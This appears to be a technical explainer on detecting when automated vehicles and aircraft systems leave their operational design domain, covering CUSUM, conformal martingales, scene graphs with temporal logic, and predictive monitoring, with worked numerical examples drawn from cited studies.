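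The constraint means that false alarms are at least γ frames apart on average. The aim is to minimise the average delay under the worst combination of change time and earlier scores. The "ess sup" is a maximum that ignores histories with probability zero. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves W at zero just as conditions change, because W then has to rise the furthest to reach the alarm threshold.

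Lorden showed that when γ is large, no method can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

ln(γ) / D frames,

and that CUSUM with b = ln(γ) achieves it. This is a first-order result: the ratio of the true delay to the formula approaches 1 as γ grows, but a difference of a few frames can remain. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided that its threshold is set to give exactly that false-alarm rate.

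While conditions are inside the ODD, the chance that the evidence counted from any given frame will ever reach b is at most e⁻ᵇ. False alarms are therefore at least eᵇ frames apart on average, and setting b = ln(γ) makes that average at least γ. After the change, the total climbs by D per frame and reaches the threshold in b / D frames. Because this delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms rarer adds little to it. In the example, making them ten times rarer adds ln(10) / 0.5, or about 4.6 frames.

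Lorden's measure is pessimistic, since the scores before a real exit are rarely the worst possible. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure that averages over those earlier scores. Xie and colleagues note that CUSUM's delay is the same under both measures.

### Three seconds or 53 minutes

Suppose the illustrative monitor receives ten frames per second and is allowed one false alarm per 100 hours, or 3.6 million frames. The formula gives a detection delay of ln(3,600,000) / 0.5 = 15.1 / 0.5, or about 30 frames, so CUSUM detects the exit in about 3 seconds.

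A second monitor receives the same scores but, instead of adding them up, raises an alarm whenever a single score exceeds 5. Inside the ODD, this happens about once in 3.5 million frames, which is almost the same false-alarm rate as adding up the scores gives. Outside the ODD, where the mean is 1, a score still has to be four standard deviations above average to exceed 5. That happens about once in 31,600 frames, so the average delay is 53 minutes.

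The 3-second figure is slightly cautious. By a standard approximation, a threshold of b = 15.1 would put false alarms more than 600 hours apart, and a threshold of about 13.2 would meet the 100-hour target with a delay of 27 frames.

CUSUM's advantage depends on the size of the change. The table keeps both monitors as they are and varies the true mean outside the ODD (illustrative figures, rounded):

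| Mean score outside the ODD | Average delay, single-frame threshold of 5 | Average delay, CUSUM designed for a mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27 hours | 45 minutes |
| 0.5 | 8 hours | 26 seconds |
| 1 | 53 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 74 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 5 | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The single-frame threshold is faster for a very large change, such as a camera suddenly going black. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' result that such a threshold has the best chance of detecting a change at the frame on which it occurs. A monitor can run both rules side by side, but it will then raise the false alarms of both.

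### When successive frames repeat each other

These calculations assume that each frame is an independent sample, but video frames are not independent. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 100 km/h moves less than 3 metres between frames, so successive images show almost the same road, fog and dirt on the lens.

Suppose only every fifth frame adds information and the other four repeat it. The monitor then receives two useful frames per second, so one false alarm per 100 hours is one per 720,000 useful frames. The formula gives a delay of ln(720,000) / 0.5, or about 27 useful frames, which is about 13.5 seconds. If the same information were spread evenly over all the frames, D would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the delay would be similar, at about 15 seconds.

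In the extreme case, each score arrives as five exact copies and the monitor counts every copy as new evidence, so one unusual image raises the total five times as much. With the threshold still at 15.1, false alarms then occur about once a minute instead of once in 100 hours. The calculated delay would still be 3 seconds, so developers should measure false alarms on long recordings of real driving before trusting a calculated rate.

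The theory also extends to dependent data. In place of f₀(x) and f₁(x), the monitor uses the probability of each score given all the earlier ones, so each frame contributes only the information that earlier frames did not. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that under certain conditions the delay is then about ln(γ) / I, where I is the long-run average of new information per frame. This approach is hard in practice because it requires a model of how each score depends on the earlier ones, both inside the ODD and outside it.

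### Gradual changes

Fog usually thickens over seconds or minutes, so the first frames after the change look much like those before it. The formula with a constant D no longer applies, but Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) proved a general version in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*. To first order, the shortest achievable delay is the time it takes for the expected information, summed over the frames after the change, to reach ln(γ).

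Suppose the mean score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 10 seconds, or 0.01 per frame. After n frames, the accumulated information is about 0.01² × n³ / 6. Setting this equal to 15.1 gives n ≈ 97, a delay of 9.7 seconds instead of 3. The delay is proportional to the cube root of 1/slope², so a change that is ten times slower takes only about 4.6 times as long to detect. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) derives the same relationship for groups of sensors whose readings start to drift.

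This delay is measured from when the scores start to drift, which may be well before the ODD exit. If the mean score is 0.5 when visibility reaches its limit, the exit comes 5 seconds into the drift and the alarm comes 4.7 seconds after the exit. If visibility reaches its limit later in the drift, the alarm may come before the exit. Comparing published delays therefore requires checking when each measurement starts.

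Cao and colleagues advise against subtracting each score from the next. Subtraction turns a steady drift into a sudden jump that ordinary CUSUM can handle, but it also doubles the variance of the noise. In the example, each difference would have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.4. When they tried subtraction on simulated sensor data from a deteriorating aircraft engine, a trend that had been plain in the original readings almost disappeared.

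Conditions can also recover. If the information per frame fades in proportion to 1/n after the change, the total grows only as the logarithm of time, and Liang and colleagues' guarantee fails. If the nth frame contributes 0.5/n units of information, the total would take tens of thousands of years to reach 15.1. A short fog patch that thins this quickly may never trigger an alarm, however developers design the sum.

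### Unknown conditions outside the ODD

CUSUM needs f₁, the distribution of scores outside the ODD. Developers can estimate f₀ from recordings of normal operation, but an exit may involve fog, snow, smoke or a condition they never recorded. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of a single distribution before the change and another after it "extremely oversimplified".

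The earlier table shows how much a wrong guess about the mean after a shift can delay detection. CUSUM designed for a mean of 1 takes 45 minutes to detect a shift to 0.25, because each frame still lowers its total on average, and the total reaches the threshold only through a long chance run of high values. A version designed for 0.25 would take about 48 seconds.

One remedy is to test many possible distributions at once. The generalised likelihood ratio version of CUSUM considers every possible starting frame and size of change, and uses the combination that best fits the recent scores. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that, for a broad family of distributions, its delay is still ln(γ) / D to first order, with D now depending on the actual change. A small change still takes longer to detect because it supplies less evidence, but the monitor no longer loses time from having assumed the wrong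 size.

The generalised version needs more computation than ordinary CUSUM, which stores one number and updates it with one addition. The generalised version usually has to reprocess past scores at every frame, so practical versions search only a window of recent ones. Liang and colleagues require the window to be at least about as long as the expected delay. Shorter windows use less memory but can miss slow changes. The method also covers only the kinds of change its designers included. For example, a search over different means is not designed to find a change that makes the scores more variable without changing their average.

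### Conformal test martingales

Another family of methods needs no formula for either distribution. These methods compare each new input with a calibration set, a collection of normal examples that developers set aside.

A function assigns each input a nonconformity score, which is higher for inputs less like the training data. The monitor then converts the score into a p-value, the share of calibration examples whose scores are at least as high. If 20 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.01. Finally, the monitor combines the p-values by betting on them.

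*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the result as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the data are not all of the same kind. In the simplest scheme, the power martingale, each new p-value p multiplies the capital by ε × p^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 / √p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages exactly 1, so the expected capital after each bet equals the capital before it. A process with this property is called a martingale.

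Under Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with a capital of 1 has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses this threshold in its experiments. CUSUM instead limits how often false alarms occur on average. Ville's inequality does not limit how long the monitor takes to detect a change.

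A long period of normal driving makes detection slower. On normal frames the factor averages 1, but its logarithm averages −0.19, so the capital usually shrinks. After 1,000 normal frames, or 100 seconds of video, the logarithm of the capital is typically about −190. If every p-value then falls to 0.01, the capital takes around 125 frames to reach 1,000, compared with five from a fresh start. Practical versions therefore restart the bet, use a short window or feed the capital into a CUSUM-style sum. Each of these changes the false-alarm guarantee, because a monitor that keeps starting new bets has more chances of a false alarm.

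The guarantee also assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. Frames from a drive are not exchangeable, since shuffling them would produce an impossible video. Suppose the car passes something mildly unusual, with a p-value of 0.05, and ten nearly identical frames show it. The capital grows by a factor of 3,125, well past the threshold of 1,000. This sets off an alarm even though one normal frame in twenty is this unusual, and the chance of a false alarm was supposed to be one in a thousand.

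Conformal martingales test for changes in the data but do not measure how harmful those changes are. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tested them on changes in how often each class of input occurred, with 50 runs per setting, and found that they do not in general distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. When a harmful change came early in deployment, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of runs, although it reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. They compared new data with earlier data from deployment, so an early change left little normal data for comparison. A fixed calibration set avoids this weakness.

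### Detectors for driving video

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applied conformal martingales to an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. A car approached a stationary vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h, and a neural network estimated the distance from camera images at 20 frames per second. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, but the network's training images covered only 0 to 20, so 20 served as the boundary of the validated conditions.

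They built two detectors. One used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, usually less accurately if the image is unlike its training data. This detector rebuilt each frame several times, calculated a p-value for each version, combined the p-values into a martingale and accumulated the results over time in a CUSUM-style sum. The other used a network trained to map normal images close to a central point, with distance from that point as the nonconformity score. It computed a martingale over a sliding window of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames.

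Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes in which the rain gradually increased. It stayed below 20 in 108 episodes and went above 20 in the other 92. Both detectors caught all 92. Depending on the settings, the average delay after the rain passed 20 was 18 to 20 frames for the first detector and 12 to 21 for the second, or between 0.6 and 1 second. Each setting produced at most two false alarms in the 108 normal episodes, and several produced none. With a window of 20 frames, raising the threshold from 16 to 17 removed the only false alarm and added 1.3 frames of delay.

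The detection results are good, but the false-alarm results cover very little driving. In the normal run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe, the car stopped after 7 seconds. If the other runs were about as long, 108 episodes total about 13 minutes. Seeing no false alarms in 13 minutes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per hour, over a thousand times the target of one per 100 hours. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with a short enough delay, and they do not describe testing those settings on a separate set of episodes.

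Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive frames are correlated and that the p-values in the sliding window may not be independent, but they argue that frames in a short window differ mainly by random noise and can be treated as exchangeable. The first detector does not compare different frames within its martingale, but its rebuilt images all come from the same original and tend to be unusual together. In normal conditions, when the car passed a speed limit sign that the autoencoder rebuilt poorly, the p-values fell and the martingale rose, though the sliding window reacted less.

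The sliding-window detector also ran faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with 10 rebuilt images and 75 with 20. A new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds, so with 20 images the autoencoder could not have kept up on the desktop computer in the study.

In a second experiment, black lines painted on the simulated road misled a self-driving network. As on the runway, an unfamiliar image did not always lead to a failure. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69.

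Unusual motion may not be visible in any single frame. *Robust Out-of-distribution Motion Detection and Localization in Autonomous CPS* (2021) tested a detector for it on 300 simulated driving videos of 60 frames each. The unusual events included rain, crashes, dangerous tailgating, vehicles or pedestrians cutting into the lane, and turns at junctions. The detector computed a martingale over 10 frames and raised an alarm if the martingale's logarithm stayed above a threshold for at least 10 frames. It found more of the events than two earlier detectors and had fewer false alarms. The persistence rule filters out brief disturbances but adds a delay equal to a sixth of each video. The test counted turns at junctions as unusual, although most road vehicles' ODDs would permit them.

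### Errors that switch between hidden states

Even normal scores may not follow one stable distribution. The trajectory predictors that self-driving cars use to forecast where nearby vehicles will go, for example, make small errors on quiet roads and larger ones in dense traffic. A monitor tuned only to small errors will raise alarms at busy junctions, although these may be well inside the ODD.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, model these errors with a hidden Markov model. At each step the situation is in either a low-error or a high-error state, which the monitor cannot observe directly. Each state has its own distribution of errors and a fixed probability of switching to the other. A two-state model fitted best for two predictors on three real traffic datasets: NGSIM (American motorways), nuScenes (mixed traffic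 in Boston and Singapore) and ApolloScape (dense traffic in Beijing). The probability of switching at each step was 0.15 for vehicles following each other on a motorway and 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians.

Their monitor, called DC-MMD, works in five steps:

1. It pairs each error with the previous one. Pairs show how often errors switch between low and high, which a list of single errors would not.
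2. It collects the pairs in blocks of 50 steps.
3. It measures how far the distribution of pairs in each block is from the distribution in normal data. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar pairs are within each group with how similar they are across the two groups.
4. It subtracts a fixed offset, close to the average discrepancy of normal blocks, and adds the result to a running total with a floor at zero, as in CUSUM.
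5. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

The method needs no model of the errors after the change. Guo and Su adapt existing proofs to show that the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, as in Lorden's formula. The proofs require that the normal errors follow the hidden Markov model and that the errors after the change differ from them by more than the offset. One constant in the false-alarm bound has no numerical value, so a developer cannot use the bound alone to find the threshold that gives one false alarm per 100 hours.

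The tests introduced changes by shifting recorded vehicle positions by at most 1 metre, and about half a metre on average. This kept the movements plausible but raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89. The table compares DC-MMD with three versions of CUSUM and with a score that treats each step separately. The false-flag rate is the share of normal cases that a monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the changed cases.

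| Monitor | False-flag rate: motorway | Mixed urban | Dense urban | Delay in steps (normally distributed errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 24% | 31% | 39% | 17.5 |
| CUSUM with separate error modes | 36% | 43% | 51% | 26.9 |
| CUSUM with a mixture of normal distributions | 41% | 48% | 56% | 36.2 |
| Ordinary CUSUM | 44% | 52% | 61% | 41.4 |
| Single-step likelihood | 62% | 71% | 78% | 59.4 |

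DC-MMD did best throughout, and every method that combined steps beat the one that did not. When large errors were more common than under a normal distribution, DC-MMD's delay rose by 17 to 18%, compared with 38 to 52% for ordinary CUSUM. In one test, however, a simpler method kept pace. Guo and Su gave a version of CUSUM a suitable minimum size of change to look for, and it took 16.4 steps, compared with 16.7 for DC-MMD. The main benefit of DC-MMD is that developers do not have to choose that size in advance.

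The delays are harder to interpret than the ranking. Guo and Su report the delays in the table at a mean time to false alarm of "about 2" but give no unit, so readers cannot convert it into false alarms per hour. The published procedure can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block. If a change occurred just after the start of a block, the alarm would come almost 50 steps later, which is difficult to reconcile with a worst-case average delay of 17.5. Guo and Su mention updating the discrepancy over a sliding window, which might explain the shorter delays, but that differs from the procedure they set out.

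The monitor also receives forecast-error scores late, because the error is known only once the forecast period has passed and the other vehicles' real paths are available. If a predictor looks 3 seconds ahead, the full error of a forecast made at the moment of an ODD exit is available 3 seconds later, and the monitor can't start adding it up until then. A score from the camera image is available almost at once, but it measures how the scene looks, not how well the predictor performs in it.

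## Analysing a situation as a sequence of scenes

Suppose a car's ODD covers two-lane country roads but excludes roadworks where traffic from both directions takes turns in a single lane. At such roadworks, one camera image might show vehicles coming towards the car, and another taken a minute later might show vehicles driving ahead of it. Both images would look normal for a country road. A monitor can detect that the car has left its ODD only by establishing that both groups of vehicles used the same lane. No single measurement goes out of range, so change-point detection would not help unless one of its scores measured how traffic uses the lane.

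Engineers can detect an exit from the operational design domain by comparing the current sequence of scenes with scenarios collected in advance, or by checking it against rules about the order and duration of events.

### Recombining scenes from aircraft encounters

Anilkumar Girija and colleagues chose the comparison with scenarios for their work on aircraft collision avoidance. The current system, TCAS II, has greatly reduced mid-air collisions, but its simple rules also produce false alerts, which add to the workload of pilots and controllers. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice to pilots in tables too large for current aircraft computers. A neural network can compress the tables but may not reproduce them exactly, so it needs its own ODD and monitor.

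The DLR method has three steps:

1. Generate scenarios from the ODD description and store them in a database.
2. Cut each scenario into scenes.
3. Rearrange the scenes into new, synthetic scenarios, so that the monitor has more examples to draw on.

The monitor then uses the scenarios to assess what the system may encounter next. Only the paper's abstract is openly available. It gives no results and does not explain how the team chooses which scenes to join or how the monitor compares a live encounter with the database.

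*Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model for Testing AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper by much of the same team, describes how they created 1,800 scenarios in which two aircraft nearly collide. They ran the scenarios in the flight simulator FlightGear and compared the ACAS X advice with predefined requirements. Cutting each scenario into four scenes would give 7,200 scenes. Choosing one scene for each of the four positions would then give about ten trillion scenarios, with new sequences of events but no new conditions, because they would all reuse the same 7,200 scenes.

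The contents of a scene depend on the system. Christensen and colleagues used five values for the vertical half of a neural collision-avoidance system: the height difference between the two aircraft (up to 3,000 feet either way), each aircraft's vertical rate, the time until the aircraft are closest (up to 40 seconds) and the previous advice. The aircraft carrying the system could climb or descend at up to 3,000 feet per minute, but the other aircraft always flew level. The invented encounter below keeps these limits, except that the other aircraft can climb or descend at up to 500 feet per minute.

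| Scene | Time to closest approach | Other aircraft's height above own | Own vertical rate | Other aircraft's vertical rate | Previous advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 s | 900 ft | 0 ft/min | 0 ft/min | none |
| 2 | 30 s | 880 ft | 0 ft/min | −240 ft/min | none |
| 3 | 20 s | 820 ft | 0 ft/min | −480 ft/min | none |
| 4 | 10 s | 825 ft | −1,500 ft/min | −960 ft/min | descend |

The first three scenes are inside this ODD. The situation leaves it just after scene 3, when the other aircraft's descent rate exceeds 500 feet per minute, and a monitor that checks each scene separately would not raise an alarm before then. A monitor with a database could look up stored scenarios that begin like scenes 1 and 2. If the descent becomes faster in many of them, the monitor could warn at scene 2, with 30 seconds left instead of fewer than 20. This works only if the database contains scenarios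 that leave the ODD, and a generator that draws every value from within the permitted ranges will never produce such scenarios.

### Impossible encounters and misleading frequencies

Recombined scenes may not fit together. Suppose another stored encounter has a scene in which the other aircraft is 400 feet below, with 20 seconds to go. Placing that scene after scene 2 changes the height difference by 1,280 feet in 10 seconds, or 7,680 feet per minute. Each scene is inside the ODD, but the two aircraft could not fly this scenario because the ODD's limits allow their height difference to change by at most 3,500 feet per minute.

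A check on the height difference would reject that join, but other faults are harder to find. The new height must also match the vertical rates in both scenes. If the system advised a descent in one scene, the next cannot list "climb" as the previous advice. The five values also omit the other aircraft's direction of approach, so two scenes may fit together vertically even though one shows an aircraft ahead and the other shows one approaching from behind. The horizontal half of the system uses range, bearing, heading and speed, and would need its own checks.

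Even a physically possible join depends on two scenes with the same values being interchangeable, and they may not be. If air traffic control has told one pilot to level off after another 200 feet and another pilot to keep descending, their aircraft can have the same values in scene 3 but behave differently in scene 4.

Removing impossible scenarios also doesn't correct how often the remaining ones occur. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 real encounters that begin like scenes 1 and 2 go on to leave the ODD. In the database, half of the matching scenarios do so, because the generator spread the vertical rates evenly over a wide range. A monitor that takes its probabilities from the database will estimate the chance of an exit at 50% instead of 0.5%. If it warns whenever the chance is above 10%, it will warn in all 1,000 encounters and be wrong in 995. This would be a poor outcome because the system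 it would succeed already gives too many false alerts.

Developers can correct this by weighting each scenario based on recorded traffic. But they need enough recordings to estimate the weights, and they may have turned to synthetic scenarios because they had too little data. I would want such a monitor tested on real encounters that were not used to build the database, since synthetic test cases would share the database's errors.

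### Scene graphs

A short list of numbers can describe two aircraft, but a street contains a changing number of vehicles, people and lanes. A scene graph represents them as points joined by labelled arrows. Each point stands for an object, such as a van or a lane, and each arrow stands for a relationship, such as "is in" or "is too close to". The points can also store values such as speed.

Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, use graphs of this kind as patterns that a real scene can match. One of their examples comes from an American catalogue of situations that lead to crashes. A car on a two-lane city street finds an obstacle in its lane and has to pass it on the wrong side of the road. They divide this scenario into five phases:

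1. The car approaches the obstacle and stays at least 5 metres from it.
2. It changes lane, at least 30 metres from any oncoming vehicle and 5 metres from the obstacle.
3. It passes in the oncoming lane, still at least 30 metres from any oncoming vehicle and now at least 2 metres from the obstacle.
4. Once it is at least 5 metres past the obstacle, it starts to move back, at least 20 metres from any oncoming vehicle.
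5. It continues in its original lane.

Their algorithm searches a scene's graph for a part with the same kinds of objects and relationships as the pattern, then compares the distances. This search problem is NP-complete, meaning that every known method can become extremely slow as the graphs grow, and the team acknowledges that this limits the algorithm's use in a moving vehicle. The algorithm also assumes that the pattern fits only one part of the graph, so with two oncoming cars it might measure the distance only to the farther one.

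The algorithm judges one scene at a time, so checking that the phases come in the right order takes a further step. Temporal logic offers a precise way to write such requirements. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- G means "in this scene and every later one".
- F means "in this scene or some later one".
- X means "in the next scene".
- U means "until".

### Following the same vehicle through time

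*Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) combines scene graphs with temporal logic to monitor traffic rules. One example is the law in the US state of Virginia against following another vehicle too closely. A car that is too close for a moment is not yet following, so suppose that two scenes in a row count. The rule could then be

G ¬(tooClose ∧ X tooClose),

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, it must never happen that the car is too close to some vehicle in one scene and too close to some vehicle in the next.

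This version gives a false alarm when the car is briefly too close to a van, changes lane and is briefly too close to a different car. It has not followed either of them. The rule has to refer to the same vehicle both times:

for every vehicle e: G ¬(tooCloseTo(e) ∧ X tooCloseTo(e)).

The monitor turns the rule into a small state machine and runs a separate copy for each vehicle. When the car is too close to the van, the van's copy moves to a "close once" state. If the van is no longer too close in the next scene, that copy stops without a violation, and the other car's copy starts from the beginning.

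Some rules involve three objects, such as two vehicles and the junction where they meet, and need a separate copy for every combination of objects at every starting time. For the study's recordings, a simple program would have needed so many copies that the number has about 28,000 digits. Grouping copies that would behave identically reduced this to around 100 million.

Tracking individual objects matters for a sizeable minority of traffic rules. The traffic chapter of Virginia's driving code has 207 sections, of which 114 apply to automated vehicles. An earlier method, which used scene graphs without tracking individual objects, could fully express 87 of the 114. The new one can express 110. The other four, such as a ban on reckless driving, are too vague for any logic to express. The earlier method could not fully express five of the 12 sections on right of way, because the monitor has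 to keep track of who arrived first.

The team then monitored three research driving systems in the CARLA simulator. In 30 test runs, the systems broke the rules 45 times:

- In 34 cases, they failed to give way to a vehicle that had reached a junction first.
- In nine cases, they left a junction in the wrong lane.
- In two cases, they passed a bicycle too closely, but only under a limit that the team had raised from 2 to 7 metres because no vehicle broke the original one.

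These counts depend on how the team defined each relationship. In a separate recorded scenario, the monitor reported three failures to give way by vehicles that had stopped several metres short of the stop line. The scene graph did not count them as being at the junction, so they lost their place in the queue. Some of the 34 cases could have the same cause.

Speed is also a concern. The team allowed half a second per scene to check 12 versions of the rules on a server processor. With all 12 running in parallel, 99.63% of scenes met the limit, but the slowest took 13.46 seconds. Checking takes longer as the number of objects grows, so the monitor is most likely to fall behind in crowded scenes. These times exclude building the scene graph, which in this study came directly from the simulator's records.

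### From driving rules to ODD rules

All of these rules govern how vehicles drive, and a violation means that a driver or driving system did something wrong. An ODD rule can be broken without anyone being at fault. At the roadworks, for example, the car has to start its fallback even if everyone is driving perfectly.

The rule for the roadworks can take the same form:

for every lane ℓ and all vehicles a and b: G (oncoming(a, ℓ) → G ¬leaving(b, ℓ)),

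where → means "if … then". Once any vehicle has come towards the car in a lane, no vehicle may drive away from the car in that lane. Suppose the car is waiting in a queue at a temporary traffic light. Oncoming vehicles come through the single lane, the light changes, and the vehicles at the front of the queue set off into the lane that the others have just left. This breaks the rule while the car is still waiting, so the alarm comes before it enters the roadworks.

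The rule also gives a false alarm when a vehicle ahead pulls into the oncoming lane to overtake. Developers could require vehicle b to stay in the lane for five seconds, which is ten successive scenes at two scenes per second. This would prevent most of these false alarms but delay genuine ones by five seconds, which is acceptable for a car in a queue.

The monitor must also keep the lane in memory after vehicle a has gone. The method in *Scene Flow Specifications* keeps every object in the graph after it leaves the sensors' view. It retains facts that should not change, such as which lanes connect, and discards those that might, such as the colour of a traffic light.

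Researchers have already monitored ODD rules written in a related language, Traffic Sequence Charts, which describes a scenario as a series of diagrams, each with a precise logical meaning. Petersen's bachelor's thesis, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Aspects of Operational Design Domains* (2024), used it to specify an ODD that included the changing behaviour of traffic. He adapted an existing monitor for driving behaviour, and in the CARLA simulator it detected changes between "inside" and "outside" the ODD in less than 0.1 seconds. This reaction time was measured on simulated data and does not show how well the monitor would recognise the same situations through a real camera.

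*Runtime Monitoring of Complex Scenario-based Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions* (Stemmer, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) shows that developers can build such monitors for realistic requirements even though a vehicle records its surroundings only at intervals. DLR's *Scenario-based Monitoring* lists handing control to the driver when the vehicle leaves the ODD as one possible use, but describes the technology as an experimental proof of concept.

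### Traffic situations that match nothing in the catalogue

Rules can only exclude situations that someone thought of, but with a catalogue of known situations, anything that matches no entry counts as new. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, December 2025) proposes using such a catalogue in vehicles that collect data. The radar, lidar and cameras on a modern vehicle produce about 5 gigabytes per second, so recording everything is expensive. The proposed monitor starts recording when the current situation matches no entry and stops when it matches one again.

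Their example starts with an empty catalogue on a simulated two-lane motorway, so the vehicle records everything. After the first day, experts look through the data and add three entries:

- The vehicle is in the left lane.
- The vehicle is in the right lane with no other car in range.
- Another car is in the left lane, at least 50 metres behind the vehicle.

Each entry is a logical formula, so the experts can see exactly why a situation counted as known or new. The method needs no training data, but the experts have to spend time writing the entries.

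The purpose is to find data that could help developers extend an ODD. To use the catalogue as an ODD monitor, they would have to treat every unlisted situation as outside the ODD, which would cause many needless alarms until the catalogue was nearly complete. The detector can also miss new situations. The example describes only cars and lanes, so a fallen tree on an otherwise empty road matches the second entry. The detector also checks single moments, so a car in the left lane that closes from 95 to 55 metres behind the test vehicle in two seconds matches the third entry throughout, even though it is travelling 72 km/h faster than the test vehicle. The team leaves detecting new sequences to future work.

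### Objects that vanish, jump or change

So far, the monitor has relied on a correct list of objects. In a real vehicle, that list comes from a detector, which makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues sort them into four kinds: missed objects, ghost objects that do not exist, wrong classes and wrong sizes. One indirect way to find such mistakes is to compare each list with the ones before it. An object that is in clear view should still be there in the next scene:

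for every object e: G (seen(e) ∧ ¬nearEdge(e) ∧ ¬hidden(e) → X seen(e)).

Physical limits provide further checks. If the detector places a lorry 80 metres ahead in one frame and 60 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, the distance has shrunk at 720 km/h, so at least one of the two positions must be wrong. These checks catch errors that come and go, but they miss errors that persist:

| Kind of error | A consistency check can catch | A consistency check will miss |
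|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A lorry that disappears in mid-view | A lorry that the detector never finds |
| Ghost object | A car that appears from nowhere 20 metres ahead | A reflection that looks like a car in every frame |
| Wrong class | A pedestrian who becomes a cyclist and then a pedestrian again | A pedestrian labelled as a post throughout |
| Wrong size | A van whose width doubles between frames | A van that appears too narrow in every frame |

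Designers also have to choose how long the monitor waits before it reacts. A detector may lose an object for a single frame without danger, but waiting for more frames uses up distance that the vehicle may need for braking. At 100 km/h and ten frames per second, waiting for five missing frames takes half a second, in which the car travels 14 metres. A monitor can instead count inconsistencies and feed the count into a change-point method, which would show whether the detector is becoming less reliable.

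All of these checks depend on recognising the same object from one scene to the next. *Scene Flow Specifications* took each object's identity from the simulator, but a real vehicle needs tracking software. If the tracker loses a van behind a lorry and gives it a new identity when it reappears, the monitor restarts its count. The study's more realistic rule on following too closely required 2.5 seconds behind the same vehicle, so if a tracker changed that vehicle's identity every 2 seconds, the monitor would never detect a violation.

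### When the scene itself is wrong

The most serious failures occur when the detector is outside its own ODD. Suppose the data-collection vehicle is in the right lane when fog hides every other car. The detector reports an empty road, so the situation matches the second catalogue entry, "no other car in range", and the failure makes the scene look ordinary. Consistency checks may catch the cars' disappearance, but they may miss it if the fog came on gradually and each car faded at the edge of the detector's range.

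Many temporal rules cannot detect violations by vehicles missing from the scene graph, because a rule about every vehicle applies only to the vehicles in the graph. In the roadworks example, if rain hides the oncoming traffic, the monitor does not detect that the lane carried vehicles in both directions.

One way to avoid errors in naming and locating objects is to do without the list of objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal rules directly to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from sensor data. In several robot manipulation tasks, the monitors' results closely matched what had happened. However, the embeddings still come from a trained network, and fog or a dirty lens could distort them too.

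A more direct remedy is to check the conditions for perception before using the scene, for example with image statistics or a separate visibility sensor, and to report "unknown" if they do not hold. Developers can also write rules that require positive evidence. The second catalogue entry could require that the detector finds lane markings for 150 metres ahead as well as no cars. In fog, the detector loses the markings along with the cars, so the situation no longer matches the entry.

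## Predicting an exit before it happens

A predictive monitor is designed to warn of an ODD exit before it happens, so that the fallback can start earlier. At each step, it estimates the probability that conditions will be outside the ODD k steps later. With a reading every half second, k = 20 means 10 seconds ahead.

The probability that the vehicle will be outside its operational design domain 10 seconds from now differs from the probability that it will exit at some point in those 10 seconds. If fog reduces visibility below the limit after 4 seconds and lifts after 8, the exit counts towards the second probability but not the first. For a quantity that drifts at random with no trend, the chance of crossing a limit at some point during a period is about twice the chance of being beyond it at the end. Developers therefore need to specify which probability they mean before they choose a threshold.

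### Forecasting the measured conditions

Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, forecast the ODD parameters themselves. Their method has five steps:

1. Sensors measure the ODD parameters, such as visibility, speed or tyre pressure. The readings at time t are Gₜ.
2. Behind the readings is a hidden state Fₜ. In the simplest version this is the true value, and the sensor adds noise: Gₜ = Fₜ + Vₜ.
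3. The hidden state changes a little at random from one step to the next: Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + Wₜ.
4. The system uses all the readings so far to estimate the hidden state, then applies step 3 k times. Each application adds uncertainty, so the forecast becomes wider the further ahead it looks.
5. The system adds up the part of the forecast that is outside the permitted region and compares this probability with two thresholds. Above the lower one it issues a standard warning, and above the higher one a critical warning.

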